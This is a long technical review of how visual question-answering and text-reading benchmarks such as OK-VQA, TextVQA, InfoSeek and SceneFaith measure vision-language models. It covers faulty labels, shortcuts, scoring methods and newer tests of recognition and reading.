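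Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, measured how much of the loss comes from keeping the wrong tokens. For each image, they searched for the set of tokens that best supported a range of questions about it, which took about half an hour on a high-end graphics chip. On 180 images from nine benchmarks, including TextVQA, the best existing method kept 83.5% of the full score with a fifth of the tokens. The search kept 96.2%, or 91.4% after the researchers removed practice questions that overlapped with the test. The improvement was especially large for documents, charts and diagrams, so much of the damage to reading in earlier studies probably came from discarding the wrong tokens. PaliGemma 2's resolution results are better evidence on this point, because shrinking a whole image involves no choice about which parts to keep.

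## How much of each score reflects the ability it is named for?

A model can answer some OK-VQA questions without outside knowledge, and some TextVQA questions without reading the text in the image. It can also know the fact, or read the text correctly, and still get no credit because of how it words its answer. How much this matters depends on how common these cases are and whether they affect all models equally.

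### What OK-VQA's questions require

Jain and colleagues sorted OK-VQA's questions by what a model has to do to answer them:

- 18% require recognising an object and then finding a fact about it, like the question about why people poach elephants.
- 7% require reading text in the image.
- 12% ask for an opinion or a guess, such as which celebration the people in a photograph are enjoying.
- The remaining 63% follow no clear pattern. The example given is the question about what a picture might do if the viewer wore the proper glasses.

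They also found questions that have nothing to do with the image, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?", and questions that they thought the image alone could answer, such as "Which breed of dog is it?" The second example is debatable, because a person who has never learned the names of dog breeds can't answer it from the image alone. Recognition and knowledge overlap, so any count of questions that "need outside knowledge" depends on how the auditor separates the two.

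Jain and colleagues found that 48.9% of the test answers also occur in the training set, which helps models that choose from a list of common training answers. Some overlap is unavoidable when the answers are ordinary words, so a trained model that never receives the image gives a better estimate of how much can be scored by guessing. Salaberria and colleagues trained BERT on the questions and answers alone, and it scored 21.2%, compared with 29.6% for a version that also received image features. Guessing could therefore account for much of a weak model's score.

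Jain and colleagues built a new dataset, S3VQA, to rule out these shortcuts. They started from a labelled object in a photograph, such as a peacock, and generated questions and answers from its Wikipedia page. They then replaced the object's name with a broader term, such as "this bird", so that a model would have to recognise the object. People removed any question that was not about a fact or that could be answered from the image alone. Existing OK-VQA models scored close to zero on S3VQA. This doesn't prove that they had been guessing on OK-VQA, because S3VQA accepts only one answer per question, and many of its answers may not have been on the lists the models chose from.

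### Common knowledge or facts to look up?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, examined OK-VQA from a different angle. They asked five adults to sort 100 training questions each by what they would need to answer them:

| What the adult needed | Share of 500 questions |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 20.0% |
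| The question and the image | 50.8% |
| A Google search | 29.2% |

The first two rows add up to 70.8%, the share of questions that the adults thought they could answer without a search engine. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about four points. Only one person sorted each question, by judging what it required, so the figure is an estimate of difficulty and not a test result.

The InfoSeek team concludes that OK-VQA is unsuitable for testing rare knowledge. They give the example of a photograph of a church with the question "What days might I most commonly go to this building?" Answering "Sunday" requires recognising a church but not knowing which church it is. The team built their own benchmark, InfoSeek, from questions about specific things. PaLI-X, a large vision-language model, scored 66.1% on OK-VQA but only 22.1% on InfoSeek, even after training on it.

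This is a serious problem for anyone who uses an OK-VQA score as evidence that a model knows obscure facts. It matters less for the benchmark's stated purpose, because Marino and colleagues defined outside knowledge as knowledge from outside the image, and the link between churches and Sundays fits that definition. Common knowledge was also an obstacle in 2019, when the best models scored below 30%.

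The 20% of questions that people could answer without the image may test knowledge, but they don't test whether a model can connect it to a picture. The middle group includes questions like the one about the church as well as any that require only looking. If the questions that need a search also depend on the picture, between 29% and 80% of OK-VQA tests both seeing and outside knowledge. The range is wide because the two kinds of question in the middle group aren't counted separately.

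### Wrong and disputed answers

Reichman and colleagues judged that 41.4% of OK-VQA needed correcting and 10.6% needed removing. A question can need correcting for a fault that leaves most scores unchanged, such as one misspelt answer among several good ones, so the 41.4% should not be read as the share of questions with a wrong answer key. When they retrained leading models on their corrected version, OK-VQA 2.0, the Knowledge Augmented Transformer (KAT) increased its relative lead over the others. The faults had therefore partly hidden KAT's advantage, although the corrections changed what the models learned as well as how they were tested.

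Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023), in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations*, describe the kinds of fault that they met while studying their own model's errors on OK-VQA and similar datasets:

- wrong answers
- subjective or unanswerable questions
- typing errors and unclear wording
- questions that require neither the image nor the knowledge they were meant to test

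Salaberria and colleagues add that some of the annotators' answers are misspelt, nonsensical or empty. They found 112 training questions, just over 1%, on which no two annotators gave the same answer, although Marino and colleagues had tried to remove such questions.

Disagreement among the annotators is a bigger problem than typing errors. Whitehouse and colleagues measured it by scoring one annotator's answer to each question against the other annotators' answers. On OK-VQA, a randomly chosen answer scored 55.0% on average, the most common answer 80.9% and the least common 16.4%. By comparison, people scored 83.3% on the original VQA dataset and 85.0% on TextVQA. Part of the gap exists because OK-VQA has fewer annotators, so each answer can match only four others.

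The most common answer would score 100%, rather than 80.9%, if at least three people always agreed on it. Under the scoring formula, the shortfall implies that on roughly half of the questions only two of the five annotators gave the most common answer. A model that gives the same answer as those two still gets the highest score available on that question. PaLI-X could therefore score 66.1%, 11 points more than a typical annotator, without knowing more than that annotator does. It must have learned, in part, which of several reasonable answers people tend to write.

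*When Parameter-efficient Tuning Meets General-purpose Vision-language Models* (2023) quotes one such question, about what fruit people typically add to the top of cereal. After doubling, six of the ten reference answers are "banana", two are "strawberry" and two are "blueberry". "Banana" earns full credit, "strawberry" earns 0.6, and "raspberry" earns nothing, though all three are common on cereal. People who know what is usually put on cereal can also answer the question without seeing the picture.

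More careful collection doesn't eliminate wrong answers or disagreement among annotators. For A-OKVQA, Schwenk and colleagues asked the workers who wrote explanations to first confirm the answer or give the one they thought correct, and discarded the question if they disagreed. Whitehouse and colleagues still found wrong answers in the dataset, and a typical annotator scored only 57.3% when judged against the other nine annotators' answers.

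TextVQA has faulty labels too. *Making the V in Text-VQA Matter* (Hegde, Jahagirdar and Gangisetty, 2023) includes a question about how many kilometres are on the "sad sign". The reference answer is "1,2,3", although a question about one sign should have one number as its answer. Another question asks for the first letter on a woman's back, and the reference answer is the whole word "trinity". These examples don't show how common such errors are, but the human score of 85% suggests that they are much less of a problem than disagreement is on OK-VQA, since people usually agree on what a sign says.

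### Answering without the image

Withholding the image directly measures how much a model can score from language priors and general knowledge. Chen, Hu and colleagues gave PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, only the questions and five solved examples. It scored 23.8% on OK-VQA and 43.0% on VQA v2. PaLI-X, which received the images, scored 66.1% and 86.1%. PaLM's score was about a third of PaLI-X's on OK-VQA and half on VQA v2. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that answers are harder to guess on OK-VQA than on the more general VQA v2.

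TextVQA is harder still. With only the question, LaTr scored 11.2%, about a fifth of its full score.

A model that answers OK-VQA's question about pigeons without the image has used outside knowledge but not vision, whereas a model that names a shop or a brand in TextVQA without the image must have guessed. Chen, Hu and colleagues found a more extreme case of answering from knowledge alone in ViQuAE, a dataset that pairs trivia questions with pictures of their subjects. One of its questions is "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?" PaLM scored 31.5% on ViQuAE without any pictures, while the best system that used them scored 22.1%.

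Multiple-choice benchmarks are especially easy to answer without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. It attributes this to wording or options that leave only one plausible answer, and to facts the language model has already learned. OK-VQA and TextVQA have free-form answers, so no options can give the answer away.

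It is best to test the same model with and without the image, as *HumanVQA* (2026) does on 960 multiple-choice questions. Models scored between 49% and 60% when given no image or a plain gray one, and between 57% and 94% with the real image. The study also looks separately at the questions each model missed without the image, because a correct answer to those with the image is much better evidence that the model used it.

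Whitehouse and colleagues' model could answer many A-OKVQA questions without the image. When they removed the image and the list of detected objects from its input, its answer accuracy fell from 50.4% to 39.2%, which is still more than three quarters of the original score. With a random photograph instead, accuracy fell to 33.5%. This further drop shows that the model did respond to what was in the picture.

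### Shortcuts in TextVQA

Hegde and colleagues report that models trained on TextVQA always answered "STOP" to the question "What is written on the signboard?", whatever the picture showed. The question's wording and the training answers determined the result, as they did for the model that answered "dell" to a question about a laptop.

A less obvious shortcut is to read the text but ignore the scene. A model can answer "What is the license plate number?" from just a list of the words and numbers in the image, because a licence plate is easy to recognise by its format. To answer "What number is on the middle bike?", it must also find the middle bike. M4C answered "598" after training on TextVQA alone, but gave the correct answer, "30", when Hegde and colleagues trained it on a mixture of TextVQA, ST-VQA and general VQA questions.

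This improvement barely showed in the benchmark scores. With the mixed training data, M4C's test score rose from 39.01% to 39.16%, and the score of another model, TAP, fell from 49.71% to 47.75%. Hegde and colleagues argue that the models lost points because they relied less on biases in the dataset. This is possible, but they acknowledge that they could not measure the reduction in bias. The loss could equally come from training on general questions unlike those in the test.

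Other work gives better evidence that TextVQA rarely penalises a model for ignoring the scene. Ganz and colleagues found few questions that require combining the text with the scene, and LaTr did nearly as well without the image. TextVQA therefore mainly tests finding, reading and choosing text, and a model could score well even if it were poor at relating that text to the objects around it.

### Reading the image or reading a transcript

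Even the reading part of the score depends on what the prompt contains. The default TextVQA prompt for LLaVA, a widely used family of open models, includes the words that an OCR system found in the image. The model then has a transcript and may not need to read the picture at all. The same benchmark name covers three different tests:

| What the model receives | What a correct answer mainly shows | Validation score |
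|---|---|---|
| The photograph | The model found and read the right text | LLaVA-1.5: 47.8% |
| The photograph and a transcript | Either the model or the OCR system read the text, and the model chose the right part | LLaVA-1.5: 59.8% |
| A transcript with word positions | The OCR system read the text, and the model chose the right part | LaTr: 57.4% |

A model can depend heavily on the OCR transcript even if it can read. Without its built-in OCR system, the model described in *LLaVA-Read* (2024) scored only slightly lower on 300 text recognition tasks, falling from 220 to 194, but its accuracy in answering questions about text dropped much more sharply. This may be because recognising a word in a small test image is easier than finding the right one in a crowded photograph.

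The order of the prompt also affects scores. *Cobra* (2024) tested models built on Mamba, a type of language model that processes text in sequence and carries forward a compressed summary of it. Placing the OCR tokens before the question instead of after it improved accuracy by more than 10%, although neither the models' visual ability nor the OCR text had changed. With the tokens last, as in LLaVA's default format, most versions did worse than with no OCR tokens. *Cobra* attributes this to the models' sequential design.

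The quality of the transcript can also affect the score more than the choice of model does. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a better OCR system raised M4C's test score by 4.52 points, from 39.01% to 43.53%. Their new components for using the text raised it by only 2.41 points with the original OCR system. A developer who compared a new model using good OCR with an old one using poor OCR could easily credit the model for a gain that came from the OCR.

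*Structured Multimodal Attentions for TextVQA* runs three models on the same four transcripts, three from OCR systems of increasing quality and one corrected by people. When every model receives the human-corrected transcript, any remaining difference in their scores comes from how they use the text. Testing how well the models read the text themselves would require withholding the transcripts from all of them.

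### Training on the benchmark and leaked test material

Developers often train vision-language models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on a collection of existing datasets. That collection may include a benchmark's own training questions, which makes the term "zero-shot" unreliable. According to Chen, Hu and colleagues, InstructBLIP was trained on 26 datasets, including VQA v2 and OK-VQA. Its 55.5% on OK-VQA is therefore not a zero-shot score, although its TextVQA scores can be. Qwen-VL's training data included TextVQA's training questions.

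Training a model on the training questions is legitimate, but comparing it with a model that has never seen them is a problem, because the second model has not learned the annotators' habits.

Leaked test material is a more serious problem, and OK-VQA is vulnerable because many other datasets use the same COCO photographs. Salaberria and colleagues found that their captioning model had been fine-tuned on some of OK-VQA's test photographs and their human-written captions. Some test photographs also appear in the validation set of VQA v2, which developers sometimes add to their training data. To avoid both leaks, Salaberria and colleagues retrained the captioning model without the overlapping photographs and kept VQA v2's validation questions out of training.

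A human caption that names the animal or the dish in a test photograph makes recognition easier, even for a model that hasn't seen the answer. Recognition is half of what OK-VQA is supposed to test. Salaberria and colleagues removed the overlap before running their experiments, so their results don't show how many points it adds. A-OKVQA states that it shares no question-image pairs with OK-VQA, but the same photograph could still appear in both with different questions.

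TextVQA separates its training and test photographs better, because they come from different parts of Open Images. But both benchmarks' questions have been public since 2019, and the Allen Institute for AI offers OK-VQA's annotations for download. If a model was trained on large amounts of web data, that data could have included the questions with their answers, and a high score alone can't rule this out.

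### Right answers marked wrong

Exact matching also rejects some correct answers. Some of the errors that Whitehouse and colleagues sampled were plausible answers that failed because of a plural or a space between words. A full sentence such as "The animal is an elephant" also fails when the reference answer is "elephant".

The stemming program used for the first release of OK-VQA sometimes produced non-words. According to Salaberria and colleagues, it turned "pony tail" into "poni tail". A model that chose from a list of training answers could learn "poni tail" as a label, but a model that wrote ordinary English would miss the match unless its answer went through the same program. Version 1.1 used a better stemming method.

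Old and new forms of the answers still appear together. Hugging Face's *MIRe okvqa index*, a public collection of OK-VQA questions with retrieved passages, lists the accepted answers to a question about a blond tennis player's hairstyle. "Pony tail" and "poni tail" both score 1, while "ponytail" and "braid" score 0.667, so a model gets less credit for the usual spelling than for a non-word.

A simple remedy is to check whether the model's output contains the reference answer. *OCRBench* (2023) does this for a group of datasets that includes TextVQA, so "The sign says bud light" counts as correct if the reference is "bud light". Short answers can match by accident, as "16" does in "2016", so OCRBench drops questions whose answers have fewer than four characters, such as the one about the plane, whose answer is "jet". The method also doesn't penalize extra words, so a model that copied out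 all the text in a photograph would often be marked right without having understood the question.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) tested this approach, called LAVE, by comparing its scores with human judgements of the same answers. Among the judges tested, GPT-3.5's scores matched the human judgements best overall. The agreement held on OK-VQA, although the researchers had not used judgements of OK-VQA answers to design the prompt.

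How much LAVE improves on exact matching depends on which model produced the answers. For zero-shot models, VQA accuracy tracked human judgement poorly. It did considerably better for BLIP's answers on VQA v2 and OK-VQA, where LAVE was only slightly ahead. The researchers attribute this partly to BLIP's larger number of wrong answers, which both methods can correctly mark as wrong. Exact matching can therefore understate a zero-shot model's lead over a weaker model that has learned the expected format.

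Sinha, Jain and Chadha (2024), in *Guiding Vision-Language Model Selection for Visual Question-Answering*, also let the judge see the image. They drew 1,145 questions from each of five datasets, including OK-VQA, and had people mark answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro as right or wrong. They then compared these marks with those of GPT-4o and its smaller version:

| What the judge received with the question and answer | GPT-4o's agreement with people | GPT-4o mini's agreement |
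|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 49.9% | 52.7% |
| The image | 71.4% | 64.0% |
| The image and the reference answers | 78.5% | 80.3% |

Without reference answers, the judge has to solve the question itself, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. Even with reference answers, the better judge disagreed with people about one answer in five, so small differences between models' scores mean little, especially if the judge favors some styles of answer. These figures are for judges from 2024, and newer models may be more reliable.

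Agreement can be much higher when the answers are clear-cut facts. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) reports that BEM, a small model trained to compare answers, matched an expert's judgement in 96% of cases. It was stricter than the expert in 3% and more lenient in 1%. The expert could check answers against the relevant Wikipedia page, which is not possible for a question like which fruit belongs on cereal.

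### When flawed questions still rank models correctly

A benchmark with many bad questions can still put models in the right order. Suppose a share f of the questions is faulty. The difference between two models' scores is then

observed gap = (1 − f) × gap on sound questions + f × gap on faulty questions

If the faults affect both models equally, the last term is zero. The measured gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. For example, if 10.6% of the questions are useless, a true lead of 5 points appears as about 4.5. KAT's larger lead on the corrected OK-VQA fits this pattern.

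The defence fails when the faults favour one of the models. For example, people could answer 20% of OK-VQA questions without the image. If one model has better vision and leads by 2 points on the other 80%, while a second has a stronger language model and leads by 8 points on the 20%, their overall scores would be equal (0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8). With a slightly larger lead on the 20%, the second model would score higher overall despite its weaker vision.

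Most of the faults described here can favour one model over another. Including a transcript of the image's text in the prompt helps models that read text poorly more than those that read it well, and exact matching favours models trained on the benchmark's short answers. Rankings are most trustworthy among models with the same prompt, similar training data and the same scoring method, such as the six versions of PaliGemma 2. A gap of 10 points between two of those versions is very unlikely to come from bad labels.

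Rankings also become less reliable near the top of the scale, because faulty questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors. The two Nemotron models, for example, are 1.1 points apart on TextVQA, which is equivalent to 55 of 5,000 questions. Faulty labels, like "1,2,3" for the sad sign, or a change in how the newer model words its answers could account for the whole difference.

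## Where do current models still fail at knowledge and reading?

Many OK-VQA questions require only common facts about a kind of thing, such as the day people usually go to church. Later tests ask about one particular church, species or product, and current models still get many of these wrong. The models also sometimes misread text, answering with the word that a scene suggests instead of the word printed in it.

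### From any church to one church

InfoSeek, from 2023, pairs a photograph of the Dominus Flevit Church with questions about who designed the building (Antonio Barluzzi) and when it was built (1955). Chen, Hu and colleagues estimate that an average adult could answer 4.4% of InfoSeek questions without a search engine, compared with 70.8% of OK-VQA questions.

InfoSeek has 8,900 questions written by people. To get natural questions, the writers were shown a picture, a short description and the section headings of the matching Wikipedia article, but not the answers. Another 1.35 million questions were generated from facts in Wikidata, a public database. PaLI-X scored 22.1% on the generated questions and 10.8% on the human-written ones.

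Encyclopedic-VQA, from the same year, has about a million examples that test knowledge of similarly detailed facts. PaLI led the OK-VQA rankings at the time but scored only 13.0% on Encyclopedic-VQA.

Training on older benchmarks may even have made models worse at such questions. Without training on InfoSeek, InstructBLIP scored 7.4% on the generated questions, while BLIP-2, the model it was built from, scored 11.3%. When asked who designed a certain bridge, InstructBLIP answered "architect". BLIP-2 answered "john nash", which was also wrong (it was Thomas Telford) but named a person. Chen, Hu and colleagues suspect that training on datasets such as VQA v2 and OK-VQA led InstructBLIP to give general answers.

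They also tested how much of the difficulty came from recognition. One of their systems identified the subject of the photograph, fetched Wikipedia articles and extracted an answer. It identified the right subject 22.2% of the time and answered 18.2% of the human-written questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the right subject, the score rose to 45.6%, so poor recognition was a major cause of failure but not the only one.

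### Does the model lack the name or the fact?

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, examined this question with much newer models. Their benchmark, VC-VQA ("vision-centric" VQA), appeared in November 2026 and has 30,000 questions, divided equally among three tasks. Suppose a photograph shows three musicians:

- **Start from the picture and find a fact.** In which city was the man in the white hat born? The model has to find the man, identify him and then recall or look up his birthplace.
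- **Start from a fact and return to the picture.** Which of the three was born in the United States, and where in the picture is that person?
- **Find a detail in another picture.** What was the singer wearing at a particular concert? The given photograph was taken elsewhere, so it identifies the singer but doesn't show the clothes.

Ma, Liu and colleagues tested 21 models without help, then with the names of the relevant people or things, and finally with the evidence, which was a sentence from Wikipedia or, for the third task, the other picture. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and experts agreed with 99% of a sample of 900 judgments.

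Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 57.1% overall. The best open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, scored 54.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.5%. With the evidence, Gemini's score rose to 89.9%. This table shows the results for four models on the first and third tasks:

| Model | Fact about something in the picture: unaided | With the name | With the evidence | Detail in another picture: unaided | With the name | With the evidence |
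|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 53.2% | 55.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.8% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.9% | 63.7% | 91.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 70.6% |

On questions that require a fact about something in the picture, the strongest models fail mostly because they don't recognize the subject. Gemini gained 28 points when given the subject's name and less than two more when given the sentence containing the answer, so it could usually recall the fact once it had the name. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 24 points from the name and another 27 from the sentence, so it often failed both to recognize the subject and to recall the fact.

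GPT-5.4's low unaided score may also be due to refusals to name people. Some of the photographs come from a dataset of celebrities, and OpenAI trained earlier models not to identify real people by their faces. If GPT-5.4 behaved the same way, supplying the name would help even where it could have recognised the person.

Names also helped on the second task, raising Gemini's score from 54.1% to 93.2%, but this is weaker evidence about recognition. The answer has to include the person's identity, so supplying names gives away part of it. The rest can be easy to guess when only three people are in the picture. Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.5% when Ma, Liu and colleagues asked only for the visual detail, but 40.3% when they also required the person's identity.

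When a question asks about a detail shown in another picture, models lack the fact itself. Giving them names added only about one point on average, because knowing who a singer is doesn't reveal what they wore on one occasion. Supplying the other picture added 29 points for Gemini.

Even the small Qwen model answered about half of the questions on this task correctly without the picture that contains the answer. Guessing from the wording can't explain most of this, because models given only the question averaged about 5% across the whole benchmark. The photograph supplied with the question probably often shows the same detail. For instance, a building may look much the same in two pictures.

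Running Qwen3.6-27B as an agent that could search the web raised its overall score only from 46.5% to 54.8%. When the agent could not search for images, it scored 30.8% on questions about another picture, far below the 53.2% that the model scored unaided. The text it found may have led it away from reasonable guesses.

The newest models in this comparison are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, all released between February and April 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the exact scores may be out of date.

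### WikiVQABench

A smaller benchmark from May 2026 shows similar overall difficulty but doesn't distinguish failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. For *WikiVQABench*, Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026) used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia captions and Wikidata facts. People then reviewed 2,369 of these and kept 344, rejecting any that were wrong or could be answered from the picture alone. One question shows the Temple of the Obelisks and asks whether it is in Byblos, Tripoli, Beirut or Sidon.

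InternVL3-78B scored highest of the 15 models tested, at 75.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 70.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 66.3%. A model with 256 million parameters scored lowest, at 24.7%, which is what random guessing would achieve.

The four options make these scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest,

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

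By this formula, a model that scored 75.6% answered about 67% of the questions correctly without guessing, and one that scored 70.3% answered about 60% that way. A model can often rule out an option or two before guessing, so these estimates may be too high. The order of the top two models is also uncertain, because their 5.3-point gap amounts to 18 questions.

Some of the questions are also a poor test of useful knowledge. About 8% of all the answer options are codes, such as "D12.776.157.530.450.437" from a medical indexing system. A model that can't recall such a code from a picture may still know a great deal about the subject.

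A wrong answer about the temple could mean that the model didn't recognise it, or that it recognised it but placed it in Beirut. VC-VQA's tests with supplied names are better evidence for telling these errors apart. Their results are also consistent with GPT-5.2 naming far more subjects on Encyclopedic-VQA when it could choose from a list of 20 names.

### When the scene suggests a different word

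In *When VLMs Trust Context* (September 2026), Cheng, Wu and Chang tested whether a scene can make a model misreport plainly visible text. They slightly changed the spelling of an ordinary word, such as "leopard" to "ieopard", and used an image generator to place the altered word on a sign, label or product in a scene that suggested the normal word. They marked the text with a red rectangle and asked the model to return only the text inside it.

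The benchmark, SceneFaith, has 781 such images in 17 categories, including animals, recipes, plants and medicines. The researchers checked that the normal spelling didn't appear elsewhere in the image and that the altered word was legible in a crop without the scene.

The researchers tested 15 models from seven families and classified each answer as the printed text, the expected word, or something else. In the example, these would be "ieopard", "leopard" and perhaps "jeopard". The last column of the table shows how often the models gave the expected word after the researchers moderately blurred the text.

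| Model | Printed text | Expected word | Something else | Expected word, blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.1% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 11.0% | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 26.8% |
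| GLM-4.6V | 74.3% | 21.3% | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 60.9% | 27.5% | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.3% | 29.6% | 3.1% | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.4% | 31.9% | 2.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 61.2% | 32.4% | 6.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 48.5% | 37.9% | 13.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.5% | 44.4% | 8.1% | 51.5% |
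| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 58.5% | 9.2% | 60.5% |

When the text was clear, the models wrongly gave the expected word 26% of the time on average, and for most of them this was by far the most common error. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 made this error less often than GPT-5.2, but still made it on almost one image in five.

These figures don't show how often models misread ordinary signs, because every image was designed to mislead. When Lee and colleagues put scrambled words into ordinary printed pages, Qwen3.5-4B got only 3.0% of those words wrong. It restored the normal spelling in 27% of those errors, or less than 1% of all the scrambled words.

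Asking several models only partly protects against errors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer for 474 of the 781 images. All three were wrong on 18 of these, and on 16 of the 18 they gave the expected word.

### Misreading or overruling?

A model that answers "leopard" when the image shows "ieopard" may have mistaken the "i" for an "l", or it may have read the letter correctly and then replaced the unlikely word with a likely one. Knowledge overrides a correct reading only in the second case.

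In one example of overriding, the printed text was "uher", but the scene suggested "usher". Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, which works through a problem before answering, repeated "uher" in its written reasoning, questioned it and settled on "usher". The Instruct version, which answers directly, correctly returned "uher". At the two smaller sizes, the Thinking versions gave the expected word 17 or 18 points more often than the Instruct versions, but at the largest size there was no real difference.

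Such direct evidence is rare. The three Thinking models gave the expected word 895 times, and their reasoning contained both spellings in only seven of those cases. But a model could correct a word without writing down the original, so these seven cases don't show how common overriding is.

Changing the scene while leaving the text alone gives better evidence. Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the red rectangle grey, which left the letters' pixels, size and position unchanged.

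| Model | Expected word, full scene | Expected word, grey surroundings | Printed text, full scene | Printed text, grey surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 11.0% | 67.3% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 2.4% | 89.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 2.6% | 85.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4% | 24.3% | 47.5% | 67.9% |

With the surroundings painted grey, all four models correctly read many words that they had got wrong in the full scene, so illegible letters can't explain those errors. But the paint also removed clutter and other text, which might have made the target word easier to process.

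To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues made 150 pairs of images that placed the same patch of text in two scenes. One scene suggested the normal word, while the other presented the text as a name or code to be copied exactly. Across 11 models, the normal word was given 6.9% of the time in the copying scenes and 11.2% in the suggestive ones. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 7.3% to 17.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 0.7%. A scene's meaning does seem to influence some models, though less than the grey-paint test alone would suggest.

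Removing the scene doesn't always help, either. In this smaller set, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct's share of expected words rose from 16.7% in the suggestive scenes to 36.7% with grey surroundings. Without a scene, the model may have relied more on its general knowledge of spelling.

Misreading also causes some of these errors. Models gave the expected word instead of the misspelled one 60% of the time when the only change was a swap between a lower-case "l" and "i", but 16% of the time when two neighbouring letters were in the wrong order. A preference for familiar words would affect both kinds of misspelling, so the difference suggests that models often failed to tell the similar letters apart. Cropping the image to the text, which often also enlarged it, reduced the share of expected words to between 2% and 8% in the four models tested.

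Cheng and colleagues found that long words were more vulnerable than short ones. Models gave the expected word instead of the altered one for 14% of words with four or five letters and 45% of those with ten or more. Lee and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-VL-4B, which restored up to 10% of scrambled short words but none with eight letters or more. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how familiar the altered word still looks. Cheng and colleagues usually changed only a letter or two, which leaves a long word easy to recognise, while Lee and colleagues shuffled all the letters between the first and last.

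Lee and colleagues' measurements inside Qwen3-VL-4B support this explanation. The model gave scrambled words more attention than normal ones in several layers, so it had not overlooked them. It restored the normal spelling almost only when its internal representation of the scrambled word stayed close to that of the original. It never restored words whose letters had been replaced at random, which no longer resembled anything familiar.

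Models use the scene to guess words even when the letters are clear and the instruction is to copy them. Such guessing is sensible when the letters are unclear. A person would also read a blurred sign beside a leopard as "leopard", and TextVQA rewards the same kind of inference when part of "intel" is hidden. Fine-tuning on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on clear text from 66% to 83%. This was a small trial on similar generated images, so it is unknown how well the improvement carries over to real photographs.

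### The same question as characters and as pixels

Some models also do worse when a question is given as an image of text instead of as characters. The full *VISTA-Bench* compares the two formats using 1,500 questions and more than 30 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.9% with characters and 80.3% with images, while GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8% and the open model NEO-9B from 59.5% to 28.5%. Small print and handwriting-style fonts widened the gap.

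The benchmark's paper attributes the failures mainly to weak perception. To test this, two models received a transcript from a good OCR system. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% when given the original text as characters, 52.3% when given it as an image and 56.0% when given the transcript. The transcript recovered about half of the loss for this model and about three quarters for InternVL3.5-8B.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, reached a different conclusion, largely because of results on school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of these when they were given as text but only 30.7% when they were given as images. When it first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcript, it scored 94.8%, so it could evidently read the problems.

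The model's responses averaged 617 characters when the problems were typed but only 32 when they were shown as pictures, so it was skipping the intermediate steps. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own worked solutions, paired with pictures of the problems, and its score with pictures rose to 92.7%.

Skipping the working lowers a model's score most on arithmetic, while misreading a word can lower it on any question. Neither drop is inevitable. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the arithmetic problems when they were given as pixels (96.5%) than as characters (95.8%).

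The size of the gap also depends on the test conditions. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU questions, and it lost 13 points on VISTA-Bench's selection of 500 but only 1.4 in Sun and colleagues' test. Its scores with ordinary characters also differed, at 83.2% and 92.3%, so the choice of questions or the model settings must matter too.

Models often make fewer errors on images of real documents than on text rendered as images for a test. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with page images and 51.9% with the extracted text. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because training data includes many such pages.

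### Missing facts and misplaced expectations

The failures on VC-VQA and SceneFaith need nearly opposite remedies. Supplying the missing name or fact helps a model that can't identify a musician or give his birthplace. When a model reads "ieopard" as "leopard", the correct text is already in the image, and removing the rest of the scene often helps.

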